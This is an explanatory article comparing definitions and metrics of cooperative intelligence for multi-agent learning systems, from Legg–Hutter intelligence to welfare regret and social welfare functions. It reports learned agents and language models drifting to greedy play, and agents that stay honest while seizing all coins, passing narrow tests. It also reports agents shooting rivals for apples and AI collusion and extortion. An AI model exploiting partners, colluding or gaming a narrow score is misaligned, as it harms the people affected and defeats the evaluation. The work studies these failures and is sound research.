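# How definitions and metrics of cooperative intelligence shape what learning systems do

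## Learning agents, mixed motives and the need for a score

A working definition of cooperative intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. An agent is anything that observes a situation and acts in it, such as a person or a firm, but most of the research concerns software that learns by trial and error. Social welfare is a single number that combines the results of everyone involved.

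The term belongs to cooperative AI, a research field that took shape around 2020. Its researchers want to train agents for cooperative intelligence and test them for it. Both require a number, which training tries to increase and tests use to compare agents. In chess, nobody argues about what that number should be. Where cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, there are several reasonable numbers that rank agents differently, and on some of them the agents that do well at their partners' expense score highest.

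### Policy, reward and return

Most agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a plain number: +1 for eating an apple, say. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. The return of agent $i$ is the total reward it collects in an episode, meaning one play of the game from start to finish:

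$$R^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^i_t$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $r^i_t$ the reward at step $t$. In training, designers usually make later rewards count for less, by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ a little below 1.

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe two main ways to improve a policy. One is to keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and to correct it after every step:

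$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The agent then favours the action with the highest estimate. The other way, the policy gradient, adjusts the network directly to make actions that led to high returns more probable and those that led to low returns less probable.

Neither procedure contains a term for fairness or for harm to anybody else. Once the game and its players are in place, the designer's aims enter through $r$, and training tends towards whatever policy raises it. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) turned the video game Pong into several very different games by changing only the reward that the two players get when the ball goes out. Under the usual rule, the scorer gets +1 and the other player −1, so each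 learner has reason to put the ball past the other. If both players instead get −1 whenever the ball goes out, they have reason to keep it in play.

When several agents learn at once, each one's improvement changes the environment that the others are learning about. Du and colleagues note that when each agent has its own reward, there are also many stable outcomes that are worse than they need to be, and independent learners can easily end up in one of them.

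### Three kinds of game

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) classifies games by how far the players' interests agree. In a game of pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. In a game of pure conflict, one player's gain is always another's loss; the standard case is the zero-sum game, in which the payoffs add up to zero. Games between these extremes are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

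In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward, so a team has a single return that serves as its score, and the team with the higher score is better. Training such a team can still be hard because a shared reward doesn't show whose action earned it, but this learning problem doesn't change how teams are scored.

Two-player zero-sum games also come with a score. Each player's return determines the other's, so winning is all there is to measure. These games are also unusually easy to analyse. The minimax strategy, which makes a player's worst possible result as good as it can be, coincides with the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A standard optimisation method finds this strategy efficiently, and a player who uses it is guaranteed a minimum return against any opponent.

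Machine learning researchers long gave pure conflict more attention than its frequency deserves, perhaps because of that convenience. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the 144 games in which two players have two moves each and only the order of the payoffs matters. The overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. Adding a third player makes pure conflict even rarer, since two of the three can usually gain by siding against the other. Dafoe and colleagues also counted citations by sorting papers by keyword, which they acknowledge is a rough proxy. Machine learning and reinforcement learning papers directed about 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

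A mixed-motive game with five players produces five returns. None of them is the score by itself, and the rules of the game don't specify how to combine them.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Clean Up

The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The payoffs below are the most common in the literature, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020). The row player's payoff comes first.

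| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So defection is better whatever the partner does, and two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. In a repeated game, taking turns as the lone defector would average only 2.5 a round each, so steady cooperation is still the best they can do together.

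A game of this sort is a social dilemma: each player gains by defecting, but all lose if all defect. When more than two players move around in a shared world, cooperating takes a long series of actions rather than a single choice. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a five-player game of this kind called Clean Up. Players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow in a field, but they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate body of water, and they stop growing once the waste passes a certain level. Players can remove waste, but they have to leave the field to do it, and cleaning earns no reward. Each episode starts with the waste just past the limit, so no apples grow until someone cleans. Once someone does, a player can earn the most by being in the field. Players can also fine one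 another, which takes 1 from the reward of the player who imposes the fine and 50 from the target's.

That this is a social dilemma needed checking, since nobody can read it off a payoff table. Hughes and colleagues disabled the cleaning action for some agents, gave the rest a small group reward so that they would clean, and compared average payoffs for different numbers of cleaners. Their test asks whether all do better when all cooperate than when all defect, whether a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors, and whether at least one of two temptations to defect is present. One temptation is greed, where defecting pays more when many others cooperate. The other is fear, where it pays more when few do. Clean Up passed. (The Prisoner's Dilemma has both temptations: 5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0.)

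Clean Up is still in use, but with changes. The version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent test games, has seven players and replaces the fine with a beam that removes a player from the game for 50 steps. In *SocialJax* (2025), another suite, the river stays clean for the first 50 steps. Returns from different versions therefore can't be compared directly.

When Hughes and colleagues trained five ordinary learners in Clean Up, each on its own apples, the group failed to reach a good outcome. The researchers then kept the game and the learning algorithm and altered the reward. Each agent now lost something whenever it was ahead of the others:

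$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\, 0)$$

where $N$ is the number of players, $e_i$ is a fading total of agent $i$'s recent rewards and $\beta$ sets the strength of what the researchers liken to guilt. Groups of five such agents found solutions in which two of them kept cleaning, and the collective return was large. The result has a limit that matters for testing: the agents were quite exploitable, and a large share of the group had to have the altered reward before cooperation held.

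Language models respond to the plain version of this training in much the same way. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from several families, trained by self-play (against copies learning alongside them), converged on greedy play in all the games tried. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model at first earned more than greedy players would, then drifted towards greed. In a game about dividing coins, the agents told each other honestly what private hands they held and then proposed to take all the coins for themselves, so a test that scored only honesty would have passed them.

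### Why a return is not yet a score

Ranking agents by their own returns can give the same score to an agent that always defects and one that always cooperates. Using the payoffs above, suppose half the defector's partners always cooperate and the other half always defect. It earns 5 a round from the first half and 1 from the second, an average of 3. The cooperator also averages 3 if all its partners cooperate.

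The problem gets worse if the first test includes a reciprocator, an agent that cooperates in the opening round and then copies its partner's last move. Over a long match it earns 3 a round from the cooperators and just under 1 from the defectors, about 2 on average, so the test ranks the exploiter first. The ranking reverses when all the partners reciprocate, because the reciprocator then earns 3 a round, while the exploiter earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that.

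Experiments with people confirm that exploitation sometimes earns more than generosity and sometimes less. An extortionate strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates just often enough to keep the partner cooperating, while securing the larger share of any gain. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched people with extortionate or generous co-players. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous co-players did, because people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners, even at a cost to themselves. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found the reverse when the game ran long enough and people knew that they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate players in that study averaged more than the mutual-cooperation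 payoff, so a high payoff alone isn't evidence of cooperation.

The sum of everyone's returns has known defects as a training signal, though it may be the right score for some purposes. Hughes and colleagues object that an agent trained on a group reward gets credit for what others did, a problem that grows with the size of the group, and that such agents overfit to their particular co-players. The sum is also an incomplete measure. The same researchers hold that no single number can adequately track a system with mixed incentives, and they reported several, including the collective return, an index of equality and the amount of waste cleaned.

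In their other game, Harvest, two such measures diverged. Apples grow back only if players leave enough of them unpicked, and agents that disliked being behind others protected the orchard by fining those that ate too many. Apple consumption held up well, but the fines destroyed a large part of the group's gains, and this loss showed up only in the collective return.

### Where the research target came from

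Dafoe and colleagues wrote their agenda for a workshop on cooperative AI at the 2020 NeurIPS machine learning conference. They describe problems of cooperation as cases in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. They take the agents' basic preferences as given, and so leave aside whether a machine wants what its owner intends. They also distinguish two points of view from which cooperation can be scored: that of an individual pursuing its own goals among others, and that of a planner who cares about the whole population. They call for training environments in which cooperative abilities can be measured, but don't settle on a measure.

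Dafoe and five co-authors followed with a commentary in *Nature* in May 2021. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need* (2021), they believe that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, and they call for a science devoted to it. The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The foundation's mission is to support research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for everyone's benefit.

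That research still lacked an exact definition of what it should improve. On its website, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes cooperative intelligence as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and says that fully defining them will take further research. The foundation offers to fund new metrics of cooperative success, among other things.

### Five choices

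Anyone who builds a test in the meantime has to decide five things. In a game of Clean Up, two players might do all the cleaning and eat 20 apples each, while the other three eat 100 each.

1. A definition. The three eaters reached their goals, and the group did well. Whether they showed any cooperative intelligence depends on what the term requires of them beyond that.
2. A welfare function, the formula that combines the returns. The group's total is 340. Had everyone taken turns and eaten 60 apples, the total would have been 300, so the sum favours the first arrangement. The lowest return favours the second, and so does the product of the returns.
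3. Whose returns count. If the agents under test are the three eaters and only their returns enter the score, they average 100 and look excellent. The cleaners, on the same rule, average 20.
4. The partners. An agent that never cleans thrives among tireless cleaners and starves among players like itself.
5. A ranking rule, which turns results from many games into one order of merit. Clean Up can pay a hundred points where a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma pays at most 5, so a plain average of returns would mostly rank agents by how many apples they eat.

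## Choosing a definition of cooperative intelligence

Most definitions of cooperative intelligence start from a definition of intelligence in general. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Later researchers extended this definition to environments with other agents. They differ on whether those other agents matter only as helpers and obstacles, or whether their outcomes should also affect an agent's score.

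### Scoring an agent by its own rewards

Legg and Hutter use the set-up of reinforcement learning, with an agent whose only goal is to collect as much reward as it can. That sounds narrow, but a tester can set almost any task by choosing what earns reward. The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have observed.

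Specialists do badly on this measure. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complicated environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned reward does better. Real tests can only approximate the score, because no program can compute $K$ in general.

Other agents enter this formula only as part of $\mu$, so it makes no formal distinction between a gullible partner and an apple tree, since both yield reward to an agent that handles them well. In practice, a tester who draws environments at random also has almost no chance of getting one with any social behaviour in it, as *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) points out.

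Their solution is to take the co-players out of the environment and specify them separately. An agent's social intelligence is then its expected performance across environments, positions and co-players:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{(\mu,\, i,\, l)} R_i(\mu, l, \pi)\; w_L(l)\; w_S(i,\mu)\; w_M(\mu)$$

Here $R_i(\mu, l, \pi)$ is the average reward the agent earns in position $i$ of environment $\mu$ when the agents in line-up $l$ fill the other positions. The sum runs over every combination of environment, position and line-up. The tester picks the weights $w$, which set how much each line-up, position and environment counts. In *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence*, Insa Cabrera (2016) had already applied the approach to simple reinforcement learners to see how much teams and line-ups influence the results.

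Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use teams to distinguish cooperative from competitive social intelligence. Two positions belong to the same team if they get identical rewards at every step. Cooperative social intelligence is the ability to perform best where other agents share the same rewards, and competitive social intelligence is the ability to perform best where they compete for those rewards. Robot football has two teams of five. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Clean Up, each player is a team of one, so any cooperation has to come from an alliance the players form themselves.

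Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define social intelligence by performance alone. They deliberately leave out traits such as generosity and openness, which people associate with social intelligence but which needn't improve results. Under their definition, an agent that performs well by cheating its partners is socially intelligent, and a very sociable agent that performs poorly isn't.

The weights given to different types of partner can determine which agent ranks higher. In a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a reciprocating agent and one that always defects score about the same when their partner always defects. With an unconditional cooperator, the reciprocating agent scores about 2 points a round less than the defecting agent, and with a reciprocator it scores about 2 more. It therefore ranks higher overall when reciprocators carry more weight than unconditional cooperators.

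Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo see a circularity in choosing these weights. A rich social test needs socially intelligent co-players, but the test is meant to find out which agents are socially intelligent. They cite an earlier proposal to test in stages, giving the agents that perform best more weight in the next stage. The outcome still depends on the starting mix. In the example above, if unconditional cooperators outnumber reciprocators at the start, defectors gain weight first.

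### Own goals, social welfare and mutual gains

The working definition of cooperative intelligence requires an agent to reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which makes other agents' interests part of the target. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024), a call for entries to a competition between language-model agents, uses nearly the same wording. Other definitions exist. In *Cooperative AI*, an employee of the foundation lists six descriptions of the field collected while preparing for the job interview, and reports that people working in it still don't agree on one.

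This definition comes without a formula, and a tester has to make two choices before writing one. The tester needs a baseline for judging whether an agent promotes social welfare, which might be no player in its place, a typical player or the best player imaginable. The tester also has to decide how to weigh the agent's own success against everybody's. That weighting determines whether an agent that earns 8 and leaves the group with a total of 20 ranks above one that earns 6 and leaves it with 25. A cautious tester could avoid the weighting by putting a reference agent in the same position and requiring the tested agent to beat it on both counts, but then some pairs of agents can't be ranked.

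The organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot contest also wanted to study how current definitions of cooperative intelligence affect the solutions that people build, and they listed this on the NeurIPS website as an overarching goal. Their score was narrower than the definition. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes the score as the per-capita return of the agents under test. The organisers' *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* supports using other metrics alongside it.

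Any definition that refers to social welfare requires someone to weigh one party's gain against another's loss. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. (Concordia is a platform on which language models act out social situations in text.) They also start from Legg and Hutter and separate the co-players from the environment, but they count only goals that represent mutual gains, meaning changes that leave every party better off.

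In Smith and colleagues' formal model of a game, which has no rewards, the designers sort the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones beforehand. The score depends on the share of players who end up cooperating together. Smith and colleagues also require an agent's cooperation to resist the spread of non-cooperative strategies, stay stable where possible, and change only in favour of a better pattern.

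The drawback is that the method works only in games built for it. In such a game, the tested agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain that arise. Designers can fairly easily ensure that an agent that takes those opportunities does well. Ensuring that an agent can't do well otherwise is much harder, because the designers must not overlook a single way of profiting at a partner's expense. They also need to know in advance what cooperation looks like. That is reasonable for haggling over the price of fruit, but in a game with many players and thousands of steps, what cooperation looks like may be what the test was supposed to reveal.

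### Welfare regret in delegation games

An AI system often acts on somebody's behalf, which creates a difficulty that the working definition doesn't address. Even if two groups each have an AI system that faithfully serves them, the two systems can still face a social dilemma and produce a result that both groups regret. *Cooperative AI* treats this as the main difference between cooperative AI and alignment, the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match human values.

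Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give this situation a mathematical form. A delegation game has $n$ principals, who are people, and $n$ agents, which are machines. Each agent acts for one principal, and only agents can act. Both have preferences about the outcome, which may differ. The researchers' main example has two self-driving cars that each choose between an autobahn, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The cars' payoffs are then:

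| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car: autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car: beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The autobahn is the better choice whatever the other car does, so two self-interested cars both take it and get 3 on average. If they split up, the average is 4, which is the most they can attain. Sourbut and colleagues call the shortfall welfare regret:

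$$\hat w_\star - \hat w(\sigma)$$

Here $\sigma$ is how the agents play, $\hat w(\sigma)$ is the principals' resulting average payoff, and $\hat w_\star$ is the highest average payoff they could have had. Symbols with hats refer to the principals, and the same symbols without hats refer to the agents. If each passenger has exactly the same preferences as their car, the regret is 1.

The ideal welfare of 6 would require each car to have the autobahn to itself. The gap between 6 and 4 comes from a conflict of interests that no amount of skill can remove, so only the gap between 4 and 3 is a failure to cooperate. A test that compared the cars with the ideal would count both gaps as failures to cooperate.

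Sourbut and colleagues trace regret to four properties and measure each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment (IA) is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. They rescale both sets of preferences so that identical ones get identical numbers, and then measure the distance between them.
- Individual capability (IC) is how good a reply the agent makes to what the others are doing. It is 0 for the worst reply and 1 for the best.
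- Collective alignment (CA) is how close the players' preferences are to those of an imaginary player who cares only about overall welfare. It reaches 1 only if all of them have the same preferences.
- Collective capability (CC) is how much of the loss from selfish play the agents manage to avoid together.

For agents that make no individual mistakes, collective capability comes down to a simple fraction:

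$$CC = \frac{w(\sigma) - w_0}{w_\star - w_0}$$

where $w_0$ is the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. Two cars on the autobahn score 0. Two cars that toss a coin for it score 1, and each can expect 4 instead of 3. The measure takes no account of how they manage this, so a coin toss, a promise and a traffic law all count equally.

The central theorem of the paper puts a ceiling on regret:

$$\hat w_\star - \hat w(\sigma) \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\,\hat m^{\top}(1 - IA) \;+\; r^{*}\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - CC)(w_\star - w_0)\big] \;+\; R(\sigma)$$

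The term with IA is the loss from agents whose preferences differ from their principals'; $\hat m$ measures how strong each principal's preferences are, and $K$ is a constant. Inside the square brackets, $w_0 - w_\epsilon$ is the largest loss that individual mistakes can cause, and the rest is the loss from failing to cooperate. The factor $r^*$ converts the agents' units of welfare into the principals'. The remainder, $R(\sigma)$, accounts for agents possibly weighting the parties differently than the principals' welfare does, and is zero if the weights match.

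Because of that remainder, agents can be perfectly aligned, perfectly capable and perfectly cooperative and still miss the best result for people. Together, these three properties guarantee only that no principal can be made better off without making another worse off. Alignment alone guarantees much less. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games with two players and two moves, each agent serves its principal perfectly, yet the only stable outcome loses almost all the welfare at stake.

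They also simulated randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each, raising one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment made more difference than capability. The researchers attribute this to the ease of coordinating in such small games, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

Estimating these quantities from behaviour is harder for capability than for alignment, because an observer needs to know what the agents could have achieved but didn't. Joint behaviour can also be a poor guide to individual capability. Two unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a collective capability of 1, since they reach the best possible average payoff of 3. An observer who measured individual capability from the same moves would give each of them 0, because cooperating is the worst possible reply to a cooperator.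 The paper's estimation method therefore requires observations of the agents acting alone as well as together.

Sourbut and colleagues discuss a purist view but choose not to build on it, because it would confuse how far agents' interests agree with how well agents cope when their interests differ. On this view, if the Prisoner's Dilemma really is the whole situation, defecting is the only sensible choice, and agents with better means of cooperating would never have been in one.

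### Cooperation as a property of a group

Collective capability describes all the agents together and can't be divided between them. Barfuss and co-authors (2025) likewise treat collective cooperative intelligence as a property of a group. The reason for doing so is that some cooperation exists only in an arrangement between agents. When the two drivers in the example toss a coin, the cooperation can't be credited to either one alone, and either would be back in traffic if paired with someone who ignored the result.

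A group score is hard to use for choosing between agents because it doesn't show which member to keep, and it may change when one member moves to another group. It also needs a defined boundary, since a group can do well by harming people outside it. A group measure is more useful to a city assessing its traffic than to a manufacturer comparing two cars.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

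The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* separates cooperative capabilities, what a system is able to do, from cooperative propensities, what it tends to do. Predicting a partner's next move is a capability, while spite and a preference for a particular kind of fairness are propensities. Scores based on behaviour mix up the two. In Clean Up, an agent that could have cleaned the river but preferred to eat gets the same return as one that never found out what cleaning does.

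How to fix a bad score depends on whether the agent lacks a skill or has it and uses it selfishly. An agent that lacks the skill may need more practice or better partners to learn from. If it uses the skill selfishly, it needs a different reward, and extra practice could make matters worse. The working definition refers to an ability, so read literally, it attributes cooperative intelligence even to an agent that could promote everyone's welfare but never does.

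A propensity can also be good in one context and bad in another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of readiness to punish, which can support cooperation or cause conflict. The foundation also distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because few people would deploy an agent that others can exploit at will. In the weighted Prisoner's Dilemma, the presence of unconditional cooperators allowed the defecting agent to come first, which is another reason to make the distinction.

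Capabilities raise a more serious difficulty. In a seminar on the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that skills that help an agent do well among others can lower social welfare, even when those skills are central to cooperation. Understanding others makes it easier to deceive and manipulate them, and an agent that can commit to a peaceful agreement can also commit to carrying out a threat. So a foundation that wants cooperative intelligence to benefit everyone should concentrate on skills that robustly raise social welfare. Clifton and Martin call this differential progress, and they presented early work on a way to measure it, since nobody can otherwise tell whether it is happening.

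The extortionate players in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments fit this argument well. They gained their advantage by sticking to a rule that made their partners choose between giving in and losing even more. If they had stuck to a different rule just as consistently, they would have been reliable partners.

How far anyone can encourage the good uses of a skill without also encouraging the bad ones is an open question, and the foundation offers to fund research on it. *Cooperative AI*, whose author at first found the field's list of skills alarming, argues that these capabilities are being developed elsewhere anyway and that the field should study them and steer their development. The strength of this argument depends on how well the field can steer them. If researchers publish a general method for making credible commitments, people can also use it to make credible threats, and the fact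 that others might have found the method later doesn't help the first person threatened with it.

"Robustly" also needs a definition. A skill could raise welfare on average and still lower it sharply with certain partners. To detect that, a tester would have to compare welfare with and without the skill in each setting, and report the bad cases as well as the mean. The agent's own returns wouldn't reveal the harm, because they can rise in the bad cases too.

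### Five test cases

Simple cases with invented numbers show where the definitions disagree.

A coercive bargainer and its partner have 5 units each. The bargainer credibly threatens to destroy 4 of the partner's units, losing 1 of its own in the process, unless the partner hands over 2. If the partner complies, the bargainer ends up with 7 and the partner with 3. If the partner refuses, the bargainer ends up with 4 and the partner with 1.

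*The exploited altruist.* An agent always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that always defects. The agent gets 0 points a round and the partner gets 5. If the agent also defected, each would get 1.

Two competing firms earn 3 each, and their customers gain 10. When the firms collude to raise prices, they earn 5 each and the customers gain 4.

Two agents carry loads together and always receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. One of them is very good at the task.

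In a game like Clean Up, four players take turns cleaning and collect 60 apples each, while a fifth, the free rider, never cleans and collects 100. If the free rider also took turns cleaning, all five would get 70 each. Without the free rider, the other four would get 75 each.

The table shows how each kind of conduct rates under each measure. Universal and social intelligence cover many environments, so a single case can't establish either, and "high" in those rows means that the conduct adds to the agent's score. Under the working definition, the tested agent has to beat a reference agent on both its own return and the total of all returns. The welfare regret row treats the best outcome described in each case as the best attainable. The group row shows whether the total rises.

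| Definition | Coercive bargainer | Exploited altruist | Colluding firms | Untempted teammate | Free rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | High if the partner pays | Low | High | High | High |
| Social intelligence | High if over a third of partners pay | Low | High | High | High among cleaners |
| Own goals and social welfare | Fails | Fails, unless its goal is the partner's good | Fails if customers count | Passes | Fails against a turn-taker, passes against an empty seat |
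| Mutual gains | Fails, unless the threat is the baseline | Fails | Passes between the firms, fails if customers count | Passes | Fails against a turn-taker |
| Welfare regret | 0 if the partner pays, 2.5 if not | 0.5, against 2 if both defect | 0 between the firms, 0.67 with customers | 0 | 2 |
| Property of a group | No gain | Gain | Gain for the firms, loss with customers | Gain | Loss against a turn-taker, gain against an empty seat |

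The bargainer, the firms and the free rider can all score high on universal and social intelligence because those formulas count only the agent's own reward. Someone who accepts that premise has no reason to object to the scores, and the premise is right for some purposes. A company that wants to know how its negotiating software will do against strangers needs this score, but a high score wouldn't show that the software is cooperative.

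The disagreement about the altruist is over its goals. It fails if its goal is its own payoff, but if it cares only about its partner, it achieves its goal, raises the total from 2 to 5 and easily passes the working definition. Delegation games help because they include the person the agent represents. If that person wanted the payoff, the agent's kindness is a misalignment, and a low score for individual alignment would show it. Welfare regret alone would not, since 0.5 is a good result for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

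Whether the colluding firms meet the definition depends on who counts as a party. They cooperate and both gain, so a tester who models only the firms will find nothing wrong. *Cooperative AI* lists methods to detect and prevent collusion between AI models among the Cooperative AI Foundation's funding priorities, so the foundation doesn't count every joint gain as a success. The definition it uses can exclude collusion, but only if the tester includes the customers' losses in social welfare, which is easy to forget when the customers aren't players in the game.

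A teammate with no temptation to defect can still be called cooperative, but definitions differ on how much its success proves. Under Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition, it is a clear example of cooperative social intelligence because it and its partner share rewards. *Cooperative AI* holds that cooperative intelligence makes most sense in the context of social dilemmas, and on that view the teammate has not yet faced the relevant test. Sourbut and colleagues' measures handle this case best, because a regret of 0 with a collective alignment of 1 shows both that the agents did well and that they had no conflict to overcome.

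Whether the free rider helps or harms the group depends on the comparison. The group collects 340 apples with the free rider, and would collect 350 if that player took its turn cleaning or 300 if the fifth seat were empty. The free rider therefore loses the group 10 apples by the first comparison and adds 40 by the second. The first seems right for an agent that can clean, but it takes more work because someone has to find out what a turn-taker would have achieved. A score based on the share of players who cooperate has a related weakness. Four of the five players are cooperating, so the free rider gets most of the credit for their work unless the designers make the fifth player's choice decisive.

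A definition based on mutual gains has the same problem in the bargainer's case. The partner loses 2 relative to the peaceful starting point, but both sides gain relative to the threat, as they would in any successful extortion. The definition therefore needs a rule that an agent can't create the baseline by making the threat. Smith and colleagues can enforce such a rule because they design the games and can list the threat among the non-cooperative strategies, but someone observing agents in an open marketplace can't do this.

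Only the working definition and mutual gains count against both the bargainer and the altruist, and only once the tester has set a baseline and, for the altruist, assumed that it wants its own payoff. Welfare regret is 0 for a successful threat because welfare is measured as an average, which makes returns of 7 and 3 as good as 5 and 5. Sourbut and colleagues note that their concepts don't depend heavily on this choice of welfare function, but the bargainer's score does. If welfare were the product of the two returns, it would fall from 25 to 21 when the partner gives in to the threat, and if it were the lower return, it would fall from 5 to 3.

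## Adding up welfare across agents

The verdict on the coercive bargainer depended on the welfare function. Any definition of cooperative intelligence that mentions social welfare leaves the choice of function to the tester, and economic theory doesn't settle it. The economists Bergson and Samuelson described a social welfare function as any rule that turns a list of individual utilities into one number. Choosing among these rules requires a value judgement, as *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) points out.

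### The formulas and what they leave out

Suppose $N$ players finish an episode with returns $R^1, \dots, R^N$. The most common welfare functions are the sum, the Nash product and the minimum:

$$W_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i} R^i \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \prod_{i} (R^i - d_i) \qquad W_{\text{min}} = \min_i R^i$$

Here $d_i$ is player $i$'s disagreement value, which is what that player gets if cooperation fails. In Clean Up, nobody eats until somebody cleans, so $d_i$ is 0 and the Nash product is the returns multiplied together.

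The sum of the players' returns, or utilitarian welfare, doesn't depend on who gets what, so taking an apple from the poorest player and giving it to the richest leaves it unchanged. The minimum, which economists call egalitarian or Rawlsian welfare, depends only on the worst-off player's return, so returns of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5, 50, 50, 50 score the same.

The product is a compromise. An extra apple raises it by half if it goes to a player with 2 apples, but only by a tenth if it goes to a player with 10. However, a single zero makes the whole product zero, however well everyone else does. Negative returns are worse still, because if others fine two players down to −10 each, those two returns multiply to +100. Researchers can avoid both problems by first adding a constant to every return, but then the result depends on the constant.

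Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_{i} R^i}$$

The equality score is 1 when all players get the same amount, whatever that amount is, so four players with 1 apple each score the same as four with 50. Its lowest possible value is $1/N$, not 0, so if one player in a group of four takes everything, equality is still 0.25.

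Two more measures come from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. They studied an early version of Harvest in which players can't fine each other, but can fire a beam that removes another player from the game for 25 steps. For an episode of $T$ steps, the measures are

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t^i \qquad P = N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} I^i_t$$

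where $t^i$ is the average time step at which player $i$ collects its rewards, and $I^i_t$ is 1 if player $i$ is out of the game at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. $S$ is called sustainability, and it is low for a group that strips the orchard early. It ignores quantity, so a group that sits idle and eats a few apples at the very end gets a nearly perfect score. $P$, called peace, is the average number of players still in the game. It takes no account of whether they have anything to eat.

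These measures diverged widely in one of Perolat and colleagues' training runs. The agents began by acting at random and collected plenty of apples. As they learned to harvest faster, they found no use for the beam and stopped firing it, so peace rose. After about 900 episodes, they harvested so efficiently that they destroyed the orchard early in every episode, and the total fell to less than half of what random play had produced. Then they discovered that shooting a rival leaves more apples for the shooter. Peace declined steadily, but with fewer players harvesting at any one time, the total and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their starting levels.

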